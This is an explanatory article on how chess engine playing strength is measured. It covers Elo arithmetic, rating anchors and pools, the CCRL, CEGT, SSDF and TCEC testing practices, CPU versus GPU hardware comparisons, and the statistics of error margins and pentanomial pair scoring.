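# Measuring playing strength far above human level: engine tournaments, rating lists and self-play ratings

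## What does an Elo rating say about a player?

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the late 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Go followed about twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in 2017. No human is now strong enough to test the leading programs, so the people who build and follow them play them against one another. They collect thousands of games, analyze the results with statistical software and publish a rating for each program, usually an Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation to rate human tournament players. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1971, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

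An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. It takes a position, looks ahead through possible continuations, evaluates where they lead and returns a move. Its strength depends on its version, hardware and thinking time, so a claim about an engine's strength should state all three. The thinking time allowed in a game is called the time control. For example, 40/15 gives each side 15 minutes for 40 moves. A player's score is its points divided by games played, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Six wins, three draws and a loss make 7.5 points out of 10, a score of 0.75 or 75%.

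Elo ratings are calculated only from game scores. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* explains that performance can't be measured absolutely, only inferred from a player's results against others and those opponents' ratings. It adds that an engine's success at finding the single best move in test positions need not correspond to its strength in games. It also cites Tord Romstad, one of the programmers of the Stockfish engine, who observed that practical strength depends mainly on how bad a player's worst moves are. A rating doesn't show how bad those moves are, and two engines with opposite styles can have the same rating. It can only be used to forecast results.

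### From a rating gap to a score

The forecast rests on one assumption: a given gap in rating between two players corresponds to a given expected score. Regan shows how much follows from this alone. With no gap, the expected score must be 0.5, since the players are interchangeable. The expected scores of the two players must add up to 1. And since no score can exceed 1 however wide the gap, the curve has to flatten at both ends, which gives it the shape of a stretched S. Many curves have that shape. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

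expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The inverse turns a score S into a gap:

D = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

The 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point rating lead correspond to ten points won for each point lost. Every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

FIDE uses printed tables. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to them but requires the tables to be used as they are. The current regulations, FIDE (2023), still contain such tables, which are the source of the last column below.

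| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player | Points won for each point lost | Value in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | .50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 | .64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 | .76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 | .92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 |

FIDE's values lie close to a normal curve, the other candidate Regan names, which flattens sooner than the formula's curve. The choice of curve hardly matters for tournament players of similar strength. At a gap of 800 points, the formula still gives the weaker player an expected score of one point in a hundred games, while FIDE's table gives zero.

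The formula makes a fairly strong assumption, because score ratios multiply as rating gaps add. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A is 400 points above C and should score 91% against C, even if the two have never met. We need game results to check whether real players fit this prediction.

The forecast also assumes that the ratings are exact. In practice they contain errors, and Regan notes that players listed 200 points above their opponents score under 75% as a result. Some of them owe part of their lead to earlier luck, which does not help them in the next game.

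### Where the scale begins

The formula depends only on D, the difference between the two ratings. If one player is rated 2000 and another 1800, adding 500 to both leaves the difference at 200 and the expected score at 0.76. Adding 500 to every rating would likewise change no forecast. The engine programmer H. G. Muller explained in the forum thread *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo* that results therefore determine only the differences between ratings, and that giving each player a definite number requires an extra condition, such as that the ratings average zero.

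People choose different conditions to fix the scale of a rating list. Bayeselo, a free program by Rémi Coulom, calculates ratings from a file of game records. In an example on its page, Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating*, the top engine from a file of 37 games, Dragon 4.7.5, has a rating of 120. This is its lead over the average of the engines in the file, which Bayeselo sets to zero unless the user picks another value. It doesn't mean that Dragon is weaker than a human with a FIDE rating of 1400, the lowest FIDE publishes. Another rating program, *Ordo* (Ballicora, 2015), also lets the user choose the average. In *Ordo v0.5 (Release)*, Ballicora, posting as michiguel, reports setting it to 2400 for the whole game collection of CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer group that has published engine ratings since 2005).

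Instead of fixing the average, one can fix the rating of a single player, called an anchor, and calculate all other ratings relative to it. A list by the engine-testing site SCCT (2021) uses the engine Shredder 13 as its anchor, at 3275. Another engine on that list, Demolito, is rated about 3151, or 124 points lower, so Shredder should score about 67% against it. If SCCT had set Shredder at 2775, Demolito would be rated about 2651 and Shredder's expected score would still be 67%.

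An anchor fixes the zero point only within one rating pool, a set of players linked by games with one another, directly or through common opponents. Ratings are comparable only within a pool. If two groups have played no games against each other, the zero point of each can be chosen freely, and more games within the groups will not align them. FIDE's regulations describe its scale as arbitrary, and the familiar thresholds (colloquially 2200 for a master, formally 2500 for a grandmaster) refer to FIDE's pool. Even among human players, Regan reports a proven drift between FIDE's ratings and those of the US federation and other national bodies.

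### Lopsided scores

Games between near equals measure a rating gap much more precisely than games between unequal players. In a match of 100 games, scoring 50.5 points instead of 50 moves the estimated gap by 3.5 rating points. Raising a score of 99 by the same half point moves the estimate from 798 to 920. At 100 out of 100, the inverse formula divides by zero, and the result sets no upper limit on the gap.

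Short matches give less reliable estimates of the rating difference between two players. FIDE calls the difference for a perfect score indeterminate and enters a notional 800 points in its table. Ten wins out of ten would thus count as 800 points, while nine wins and a draw, a score of 0.95, would count as 470, so half a point changes the estimate by 330 points.

The same flatness affects the forecasts. Widening a rating gap from 0 to 200 adds 26 points per 100 games to the stronger player's expected score, but widening it from 700 to 900 adds only about one. If an engine won a hundred straight games against grandmasters, it would clearly be much stronger than they are, but the result wouldn't show whether the gap was 900 rating points or 1500. Rating a very strong player therefore requires opponents of nearly the same strength.

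Rating systems work around the problem in various ways. FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's results. If a newcomer wins their first five games against opponents rated 1600, FIDE treats this as six points from seven games against opponents with an average rating of 1657, which gives a rating of 1966. This rating is usable, but it depends partly on the imaginary games.

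Rating software with no fix for perfect scores can fail outright. In the thread *Ordo release (rating software, ELO-like)*, a user asked why four engines were all rated 3317. Ballicora replied that the calculation had not converged, and pointed to an engine called KoK that had won all its games and so had an infinite rating.

Top human players can lose rating points, but not gain any, by playing much weaker opponents. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. FIDE's table puts the grandmaster's expected score at 100%, so the grandmaster gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a loss. Before the change, FIDE treated every gap above 400 points as 400, so the grandmaster would have gained 0.8 points for a win. FIDE still applies that rule to players rated below 2650.

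### Updating one game at a time, or fitting everything at once

Human federations keep a running number for each player and nudge it as results come in. For each game one takes the actual result (1, 0.5 or 0), subtracts the expected score and multiplies by a factor called K:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

FIDE sets K at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400, at 20 for most players below that and at 40 for newcomers and many juniors. A player rated 2450 who meets one rated 2250 has an expected score of 0.76, and so gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 2.6 for a draw or 7.6 for a defeat. FIDE adds up the changes over a month and publishes a new list on the first day of the next.

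K controls how quickly older results lose their influence on a rating. The older handbook text estimates that a rating turns over in roughly 75 games when K is 10. A small K keeps ratings steady, but they lag behind a player who is improving fast. In its report on the September 2026 list, FIDE (2026) recorded that Deekshitha Modipalli, an Indian teenager, gained 297 points from two tournaments in a single month. Hardly anyone improves that much in a month, so either her old rating was far below her strength or her new one is above it. The update rule does not distinguish between these two cases.

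Updating ratings after every game also makes the order of the results matter. If two players start at 1500 with K at 20 and each wins one game against the other, the player who won first ends on 1499.4 and the other on 1500.6, although neither has done better.

Engine lists mostly use a joint fit, in which software looks for the one set of ratings that best accounts for all the results together. A post on Lichess, an online chess server, describes how the program Ordo does this. In outline, Ordo starts with a guess for every rating and calculates how many points these guesses predict for each player in the games that player actually played. It raises the ratings of players who scored more than predicted, lowers the ratings of those who scored less, and repeats until predicted and actual points agree for everyone.

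Fitting ratings to all the results at once can change an engine's rating without any new games of its own. Suppose A scores 64 out of 100 against B, and B scores 64 out of 100 against C, whose rating is fixed at 3000. The fit puts B at 3100 and A at 3200, and the formula predicts that A will score 76 out of 100 against C. When they play, A scores only 70. No three ratings can reproduce all three results exactly, so the new fit spreads the error by lowering A to 3166 and B to 3083, a loss of 17 points for B. Under the update rule, B's rating would not have changed, because a game changes only the ratings of the two engines that played it.

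Each method suits the players it rates. Humans improve and decline, so a federation wants old results to count for less over time. The older handbook also says that FIDE designed its system so that players could easily check their own ratings. A particular version of an engine on fixed hardware does not change, as the Lichess post points out, so the fit can give a three-year-old game the same weight as one from yesterday.

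### Two numbers called Elo

Magnus Carlsen tops FIDE's December 2026 list with 2804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, who both have 2792 (РИА Новости, *Непомнящий поднялся с 22-го на 16-е место в рейтинге FIDE*, 2026). He had 2840 in January (Chess.com, *Abdusattorov Bounces Back In January 2026 FIDE Ratings*, 2026). The leading engines are rated near 3650 on the lists that volunteers publish, 846 points above Carlsen's December rating. Under the Elo formula, an engine with that lead should score a little over 99 points in every 100 games against him.

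That may be close to the truth, but the two ratings are not evidence for it. Carlsen's 2804 comes from games with other humans. The engine's 3650 comes from games with other engines, plus a starting point that somebody chose. If that starting point were 500 points lower, the engine would be rated 3150 and the ratings would fit the engine results equally well, but its expected score against Carlsen would be 88%. Only games between the two pools could favour one figure over the other, and attempts to join the two scales have had to rely on them.

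Humans and engines also play under different conditions. When either player is rated 2400 or more, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes each for a 60-move game. For 2026 it also admitted some events with 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, or 75 minutes over 60 moves. According to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), Carlsen lost 19 points in the month in which he played such games at the Total Chess tour's pilot event. At 40/15 an engine has far less time than any of these players, and the list's makers choose its hardware. A match between a human and an engine would give only a rough estimate of the gap, because the engine would probably score close to 100%, where a single draw can move the estimate by more than a hundred points.

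## How do TCEC and the rating lists arrive at an engine's rating?

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, reached version 19 on 5 September 2026. The same day, Banks (2026) announced in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that CCRL's testers were starting a gauntlet for it, in which one engine plays a series of opponents that don't play one another. A second gauntlet, for Stockfish 19 running on four processors, was due to start the following Thursday. Neither version had a rating yet. CCRL follows much the same steps from announcement to published rating for every engine on its list.

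### Setting up the games

CCRL is a small group, with six testers active that week. Each tester decides which engines to play and in what format, under common rules that keep the results comparable. CCRL mostly tests stable releases and accepts private or unfinished versions case by case. Two engines normally play 30 games, or 60 if the pairing is interesting. Up to 100 games is acceptable, but the testers don't want one over-played pairing to distort the ratings. They also try not to pair engines about 400 points apart, because it is hard to estimate the size of a rating gap from lopsided scores.

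The first moves of each game come from an opening book, a stored collection of standard openings. Testers can use any general book that isn't tuned to a particular engine and whose lines stop after 12 moves a side. Each engine's own book must be switched off, and CCRL excludes engines that don't allow this. Any function that learns from earlier games must also be off, and engines may not calculate during the opponent's turn. One user, Marc Lacrosse, disliked the variety of books. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts that produce CCRL's data, replied that using a single book is easy for someone testing alone but soon becomes an issue in a large team, where everyone has preferences.

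### Fifteen minutes on an old processor

CCRL's main list is called 40/15, but few of its games need have a clock set to exactly 15 minutes. The label holds for one particular processor, an Intel i7-4770k from 2013, which gets another 15 minutes for each further 40 moves. Testers with other machines adjust the clock. They run a benchmark built into Stockfish 10, an old version, which searches exactly 3,939,338 positions. The i7-4770k takes 2,054 milliseconds. A tester gave the conversion in reply to Banks (2020), in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*:

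minutes for 40 moves = 15 × (own benchmark time in milliseconds / 2054)

In *CCRL Blitz conditions*, Ferdy measured 3,010 milliseconds for one build of Stockfish 10 on an older i7-2600k, so a tester with that machine should allow 22 minutes. Another build took 2,903 milliseconds on the same machine, which gives 21 minutes. The figure for Banks's machine is 16 minutes, rounded up.

Rounding matters more on CCRL's faster list, Blitz, which used to allow two minutes for 40 moves. In the discussion *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, several testers explained that most programs for running engine games accept only whole minutes. Alayan Feh pointed out that machines that should get anything from one and a half to two and a half minutes therefore all get two. A CCRL tester replied that he didn't believe the rounding distorted results much, because the vast majority of engines perform the same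 at short and longer time controls. But a user in the thread *CCRL Testing (@Testers)* found that in much shorter games, of ten seconds a side, older engines typically did badly and the engine Komodo did far worse against Stockfish than at normal speeds. Both views are impressions from practice, and they concern different speeds, so they could both be right.

The benchmark uses Stockfish 10, which predates the neural networks that most leading engines now use to evaluate positions, so two processors that tie on it may not run a modern engine equally fast.

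The label also depends on the reference machine. Until the end of 2019, CCRL called this list 40/40 because its reference was a slower AMD processor, on which the same amount of computation took 40 minutes. The testers changed the name to suit newer hardware and kept the old games.

The testers do not reduce an engine's time for using several processors. They run the benchmark on one processor only, and Kryukov explained that they count any gain from extra processors as the engine's own advantage. Stockfish 19 therefore needs two gauntlets and will have two ratings.

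### From game files to a rating and a margin

Testers submit their game files, and CCRL fits ratings to all of them together with Bayeselo. For the Blitz list of 16 May 2026, which now uses two minutes a side plus one second a move, CCRL (2026) fitted 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, came first with 3792. It had played 3,086 games and scored 62.2% against opponents whose ratings averaged 76 points below its own. (The plain Elo formula would turn 62.2% into a lead of 87 points. Bayeselo has its own model of draws, and three quarters of these games were draws.)

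Stockfish's rating has a margin of error of 10 points either way. Second-placed Torch is rated 3785, plus or minus 14, so the two ranges overlap. CCRL estimates an 83.3% probability that Stockfish is the stronger engine.

The margin covers only the luck of playing a limited number of games, not errors from a badly rounded clock, an opening book that suits one engine's style, or a tester's choice of opponents. If all the machines in use ran Stockfish slightly too fast, another 3,000 games would narrow the margin without correcting the error. Banks warns that a new engine's rating can fluctuate a lot in early testing and strongly advises readers to compare other lists.

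Each new joint fit can shift every rating, so CCRL's site lets readers pick any earlier list and see how far each rating has moved since then, as a tester explained in the thread *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025).

### Three other lists

CEGT, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament, dates from 2005, as does CCRL, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Its main list runs at 40/20, which its testers renamed from 40/40 years before CCRL made a similar change. Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, reported 3,003 new games in the update of 2 November 2025 and a total above two million. Version 1.6 of the engine bitbit entered the list at 3181 after 1,146 games, 12 points below version 1.5. Its error margin was 17 points, so this rating doesn't show whether the new version was weaker.

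The Swedish SSDF list goes back to the 1980s, when its testers rated dedicated chess computers, and its scale originally came from games against humans. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) gives a long time control of two hours for the first 40 moves and one hour for every 20 after that. The testers also name the computer an engine ran on, which at the time was an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X. They let engines use their own opening books, as they did with Arasan and Wasp in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Unlike a CCRL rating, an SSDF rating therefore includes the opening preparation that an engine's author supplies.

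Long games take a long time to collect. Wasp 6.5 entered the 2023 list at 3433 after 242 games, and the testers played the games of one chess computer, a Phoenix Revelation II, by hand. Ed Schröder, an engine programmer, uses much shorter games for his own list. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (Schröder, 2025) allows ten seconds for 40 moves and gives every engine at least 30,000 games. Its error margins should be tiny, but they apply only to chess played at a quarter of a second a move.

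### TCEC: leagues and a final

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is a competition that produces champions rather than a rating list. Engines start in lower leagues and win promotion to higher ones. *TCEC 19*, a report on the autumn 2020 season, describes a league in which ten engines played each other twice, for 90 games in total. Each side had 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, and the organizers set both sides' first four moves. SlowChess finished with eight more wins than losses and was promoted. Igel and Minic tied for second with five more wins than losses, and a single win over Minic gave Igel the second promotion place.

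The Premier Division, at the top, has eight engines, and the first two go on to a superfinal of 100 games. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the final points for Season 29:

| Engine | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 35 | 62.5% |
| Reckless | 34 | 60.7% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 31 | 55.4% |
| PlentyChess | 27 | 48.2% |
| Torch | 27 | 48.2% |
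| Integral | 26 | 46.4% |
| Obsidian | 23 | 41.1% |
| Berserk | 21 | 37.5% |

The points add up to 224, so each engine played every other engine eight times, for 56 games each. Two engines play each starting position twice, with colours swapped, and commentators count these pairs as well as individual games. Reckless won 14 of its 28 pairs.

The pairs matter because TCEC's organizers choose openings that favour one side. Two engines of this class nearly always draw from an even position. From an unbalanced opening, the engine with the better side often wins, and the other engine then wins when the colours are reversed, so the pair ends 1–1. To win the pair, an engine has to win with the better side and at least draw with the worse one.

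Chessdom lists the game scores of every superfinal that Stockfish has won. The last column below shows the rating gaps for some of them, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2018) | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59–41 | 63 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
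| 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

Stockfish won TCEC's latest completed season, Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. It was Stockfish's 19th title and its 12th in a row. Its score and the resulting rating gap were the same as in Season 11 in 2018, but it lost 23 games instead of two. The formula uses only game points, so the gap does not reflect the sharper openings. With 100 games, the gap is uncertain by several dozen rating points either way.

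The gap in TCEC is also larger than the one CCRL's testers have found. On the two CCRL lists that rate both Stockfish 18 and Reckless 0.9.0 under the same conditions, Reckless leads by 8 points on one and Stockfish by 7 on the other. TCEC ran later development versions of both engines, used different openings and much stronger hardware, and gave each side two hours plus 12 seconds a move. Any of these differences, or luck, could explain a larger gap, and the published results don't separate their effects.

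### Engines that need different hardware

Stockfish runs on a computer's central processor (CPU). Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, evaluates positions with a much larger neural network than Stockfish's and needs a graphics card (GPU) to do it quickly. An hour on one chip has no natural equivalent on the other, so organizers have to choose how much of each to provide, and their choice affects the score.

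CCRL's benchmark measures only CPUs, so it doesn't work for engines that run on a GPU. In the 2020 discussion, Feh gave the example of two testers who own the same graphics card, where the clock rule gives one of them two minutes and the other three because of a slower CPU. The second tester's Leela gets 50% more GPU time and will score better. A CCRL tester called GPU testing "a minefield" and added that only one member of the group was doing it at the time, which kept the problem from arising.

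The argument came up again in February 2026 over Schröder's ten-second list, for which he ran each CPU engine on one of 16 processor cores but gave Leela a whole graphics card. Andreas Matthies, who wrote the engine RubiChess, calculated that Stockfish was using about €62.50 of hardware and Leela more than €1,062.50. Another programmer, Jonathan Rosenthal, doubted that any fair configuration exists. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, agreed with Rosenthal and asked who had the better hardware in the last six TCEC finals, all of which Stockfish won against Leela. Matthies thought price was at least a rational measure, but nobody proposed a measure that both sides accepted.

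TCEC's organizers don't have a settled answer either. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* describes the new machine for Season 28 as far above any other publicly available setup. After Season 29, Banks wrote in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a thread opened by Uski (2026), that giving Leela so much GPU power was like "tying a rocket to a horse".

Leela's ranking varies accordingly. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, an older version on an RTX 2080 card shares 32nd place with a rating of 3703, 89 points behind Stockfish. On CCRL's Fischer Random list, a newer version on an RTX 5050 shares fourth. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) ranks Leela first, with 3591 from 280 games on an RTX 3060 Ti, 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13, though TCEC had by then used a development version of Stockfish 15. The lists differ in versions, cards and opponents,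 so hardware alone can't explain the rankings, but a rating for Leela means little unless the card is named. CCRL's testers include the card in the engine's name.

### One engine, several ratings

Stockfish has different ratings even within CCRL, which keeps separate lists for several forms of chess. Fischer Random chess shuffles the back-rank pieces into the same order for both sides, while Double Fischer Random shuffles each side separately. Chess324 also shuffles each side separately but keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares, which gives 18 arrangements for each side and 324 in all.

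| CCRL list | Stockfish version | Rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/15, November 2026 | quoted without a version | about 3650 | |
| Blitz, 16 May 2026 | 17.1 on eight processors | 3792 | ±10 |
| Double Fischer Random, as posted on 5 September 2026 | 17.1 | 3797 | ±17 |
| Chess324, 5 September 2026 | 18 | 3829 | ±5 |
| Fischer Random, 5 September 2026 | 18 | 4093 | ±9 |

People usually quote the 40/15 figure for Stockfish. It has no version number, so it can't be matched to the other rows. It also can't be credited to Stockfish 19, which only began playing on that list in September.

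Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points higher on the Fischer Random list than on the Chess324 list, mostly because the lists have different zero points. No game counts on both lists, so they are separate pools, and the gap doesn't show that Stockfish plays Fischer Random better.

The other engines confirm this. Sixteen engines appear on both lists in what looks like the same version. For 15 of them, including Stockfish, the Fischer Random rating is 264 to 286 points higher, as we would expect if the lists started from different baselines. The sixteenth, Halogen 16, is only 187 points higher. Its error margins on the two lists are 10 and 5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Halogen probably plays Fischer Random some 90 points worse, relative to the other engines, than it plays Chess324.

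The order at the top also changes. Reckless leads the Fischer Random list with 4101, eight points ahead of Stockfish, but trails Stockfish in Chess324 with 3822. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. One tester, Basti, runs both lists, and he had recently restarted the Chess324 list from scratch.

### Where the zero point comes from

List-makers choose their own zero points, and even a single site can use two. SCCT sets its anchor, Shredder 13, at 3275 on one list and at 3300 on another, which has faster games on several processors.

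Testers can make their ratings comparable with CCRL's by using an engine's CCRL rating as an anchor. An independent tester, mattblachess, plays at roughly CCRL's 40/15 conditions and fixes Stockfish 14 on one core at its CCRL rating of 3504. In one match, a neural network scored 16 wins, 66 draws and 18 losses against this Stockfish, which gave the network an estimated CCRL rating of 3496. Stockfish 14 is the only link to CCRL's scale, so if its 3504 is 15 points too high, or if it runs a little slowly on his computer, every estimate made this way will have the same error.

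In the thread that Banks opened in 2020, Larry Kaufman, who works on Komodo, estimated CCRL ratings for Komodo's weakened settings. He set his clock by the benchmark and played each setting for at least 200 games against CCRL engines of fairly similar strength. The results ran from 1531 for level 16 to 2778 for level 24. Using more than one opponent would reduce the effect of an error in any one opponent's rating, but an error common to all of them would still affect the results.

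When a list fixes the average of all its ratings instead of the rating of one engine, a strong newcomer lowers the ratings of the others. Suppose three engines are rated 2200, 2400 and 2600, and the list fixes the average at 2400. A new engine then joins that is 400 points stronger than the best of them. To keep the average at 2400, all the ratings must drop by 150, so the former leader goes from 2600 to 2450 without playing any worse. In a pool of thousands, a single newcomer has almost no effect, but years of strong newcomers can add up. Fixing the rating of one engine avoids this, provided that its rating relative to the others is well measured.

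### What a tournament can tell that a list cannot

A TCEC superfinal compares two engines over many games against each other, with plenty of thinking time on very strong hardware. The versions are also recent. The Stockfish that beat Reckless was dated 18 March 2026, whereas CCRL's testers generally wait for a stable release. CCRL also spreads an engine's games over many opponents, so it rarely collects 100 games between the same two engines.

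A tournament reveals less about the engines that miss the final. In the Season 29 Premier Division, Reckless lost to Stockfish by 3.5 to 4.5 over eight games, while Uski noted that Leela had scored 50% against the champion. Reckless still finished second because it did better against the rest of the field. Another forum user, Uri Blass, objected that eight games are too few to be meaningful. He looked at past superfinals instead, where Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 points against Stockfish in Seasons 23 to 28, always more than Reckless's 41. Both engines were older versions then, so those results can't show how Leela would have done in 2026. The strongest engine can also miss the final, as Stockfish did in Season 10, when it didn't lose a game but drew too often with weaker opponents.

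Superfinal scores don't measure progress either. Stockfish scored 59 points in both 2018 and 2026, but against different engines. Chessdom may well be right that each season's Stockfish is palpably stronger than the last, as it wrote after Season 28, but measuring progress requires old versions in the same pool as new ones. Rating lists have them. CCRL's Blitz list still includes Rybka 4.1 at 3212, 580 points behind Stockfish 17.1. The testers would normally avoid such a pairing, and the gap comes from chains of matches between engines of similar strength. If the rating gaps along those chains add up, Stockfish should score about 97% against Rybka.

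## How many games does it take to tell two top engines apart?

In TCEC's Season 28 superfinal, in 2025, Stockfish beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. That is a score of 57.5 out of 100, which the Elo formula converts to a rating gap of 53 Elo points. Another hundred games between the same engines would probably have given a different gap, and an error bar is an estimate of how much the gap would vary from one such match to the next.

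### The error bar on one superfinal

The calculation needs only the three counts. Treat each game as an independent trial with a result of 1, 0.5 or 0:

average result = (36 × 1 + 43 × 0.5 + 21 × 0) / 100 = 0.575

The next step is the variance, which measures how widely single results scatter around that average. It equals the average of the squared results minus the square of the average:

variance = (36 × 1 + 43 × 0.25) / 100 − 0.575² = 0.137

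The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.37. The standard error of an average over 100 games is the standard deviation divided by √100, or 0.037. In about 95 matches out of 100, the measured average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That gives 0.575 ± 0.073, or a range from 0.502 to 0.648. The Elo formula converts this range to an Elo gap between +2 and +106.

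By this calculation, a hundred games are barely enough to show which engine is stronger. If one of Stockfish's wins had been a draw, the range would have included zero. A spectator's match report, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), records that one of those wins, game 43, came when Leela lost on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in its time management.

### Scoring the games in pairs

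The calculation above assumes that games are independent, but in TCEC they are not. Engines play each unbalanced opening twice, swapping sides, so an engine that wins with the better side of a very lopsided opening will probably lose the return game. The two results tend to cancel, so the total score varies less from match to match than it would if the games were independent. The calculation overstates this variation because it treats the advantage built into the openings as luck.

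The remedy is to treat each pair of games as the unit. We can reconstruct the pair results from the match report. Leela won five pairs, and Stockfish won both games of one pair, the one with the loss on time. To finish 15 wins ahead, Stockfish must also have won 18 pairs by 1.5 to 0.5, which leaves 26 level pairs.

| Stockfish's points from the pair | How the two games went | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
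| 0 | two losses | 0 |
| 0.5 | a loss and a draw | 5 |
| 1 | two draws, or a win and a loss | 26 |
| 1.5 | a win and a draw | 18 |
| 2 | two wins | 1 |

Stockfish's developers call this five-outcome scheme the pentanomial model, and the usual win, draw and loss the trinomial one. The calculation is the same as before, but with 50 pairs instead of 100 games. Halving each pair's points keeps the average at 0.575, but the standard deviation of the pairs is only 0.168. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.024. The estimated gap is still 53, but its range is more than a third narrower, from +20 to +86. Turning the loss on time into a draw would move the range to between +18 and +81, so the result no longer depends on that bug.

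The difference between the two calculations also measures how lopsided the openings were, as Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* points out. In this match, counting games separately gives a variance per game of 0.137, and counting them in pairs gives 0.056. The difference of 0.081 is the square of the typical opening advantage, which is therefore about 0.28. Between equal engines, the favoured side in a typical opening of this final would have scored about 78%.

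Pair scoring gains little when the openings are even. Kai Laskos, an engine tester, reported in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019) that it cut the variance by 12% with one common set of short openings and by 9% with the most balanced part of that set. The saving is much larger with today's openings. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Jouni (2025) posted an interim result for a development version against Stockfish 17, a gap of 42.2 Elo with a margin of ±4.0 after 4,902 games. If the software had treated those games as independent, the margin would have been ±7.1, and reaching ±4.0 would have taken about three times as many games.

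Some testers go further and count only who won each pair. Stefan Pohl did this in January 2026 with 120,000 games among 16 engines. Pohl (2026) shows in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist (+ regular testing of Stockfish Dev-versions)* that Stockfish 17.1 leads Reckless by 32 points when he counts games and by 91 when he counts pairs. He reckons that counting pairs increases the gaps between engines by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and the error margin by a factor of less than 1.4, and concludes that the list based on pairs is much more reliable.

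He is right that it beats his first list, but mainly because the first list's margins ignore the pairing. In the Season 28 final, counting only pair wins gives Stockfish 19 wins, 26 draws and 5 losses. That is a score of 64% and a gap of 100 Elo, with a range of +36 to +171. The gap is nearly double the one from counting all five outcomes, but the evidence is no stronger, because Stockfish's score is 3.1 standard errors above an even one, against 3.2 with five outcomes.

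### Games needed for a five-point gap

The same arithmetic run backwards gives the length of match that a given gap requires. For a 95% range that just excludes zero:

games = 1.96² × variance / (score − 0.5)²

For two engines close in strength, the variance of a single game is about (1 − draw rate) / 4. A gap of 5 Elo corresponds to a score of 0.5072. If 40% of the games are drawn, the variance is 0.15 and detecting the gap takes about 11,100 games. If 90% are drawn, the variance falls to 0.025 and about 1,900 games are enough, because draws add almost no variance.

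| True gap in Elo | Games if 40% are drawn | Games if 90% are drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 690 | 110 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 5 | 11,100 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 69,600 | 11,600 |

Halving the Elo gap between two engines roughly quadruples the number of games needed to tell them apart. The table's figures are also optimistic. A match of the listed length gives a clear verdict only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push the measured gap below the true one as above it. An 80% chance of a clear verdict on a 5 Elo gap takes about twice as many games, or nearly 23,000 at the 40% draw rate.

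Thirty games, CCRL's usual number for one pairing, are too few on their own to separate two top engines. Even if three in every four games are draws, the margin is about 63 Elo either way. Rating lists reduce the margin by combining thousands of games against many opponents, but small gaps remain hard to resolve. A January 2026 list in Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* has Reckless 0.8 at 3743.3 after 39,000 games and PlentyChess 7.0 at 3738.7 after 36,000. Their margins are 3.0 and 2.6, so the difference of 4.6 only just exceeds the combined margin of about 4. Margins can also change without new games, as Leela's did when it rose from 5.2 to 8.1 between two updates.

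### Why testers gave up balanced openings

The gap doesn't stay at 5 Elo as the draw rate rises, so the last column of that table doesn't mean that testers should want as many draws as possible. When 90% of games are drawn, even an engine that wins all the others scores only 55%, so the measured gap can't exceed 35 Elo.

Leading engines already draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, and Stockfish's FAQ says that slower time controls and powerful hardware make draws even more common. Its example is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that yields a small Elo difference.

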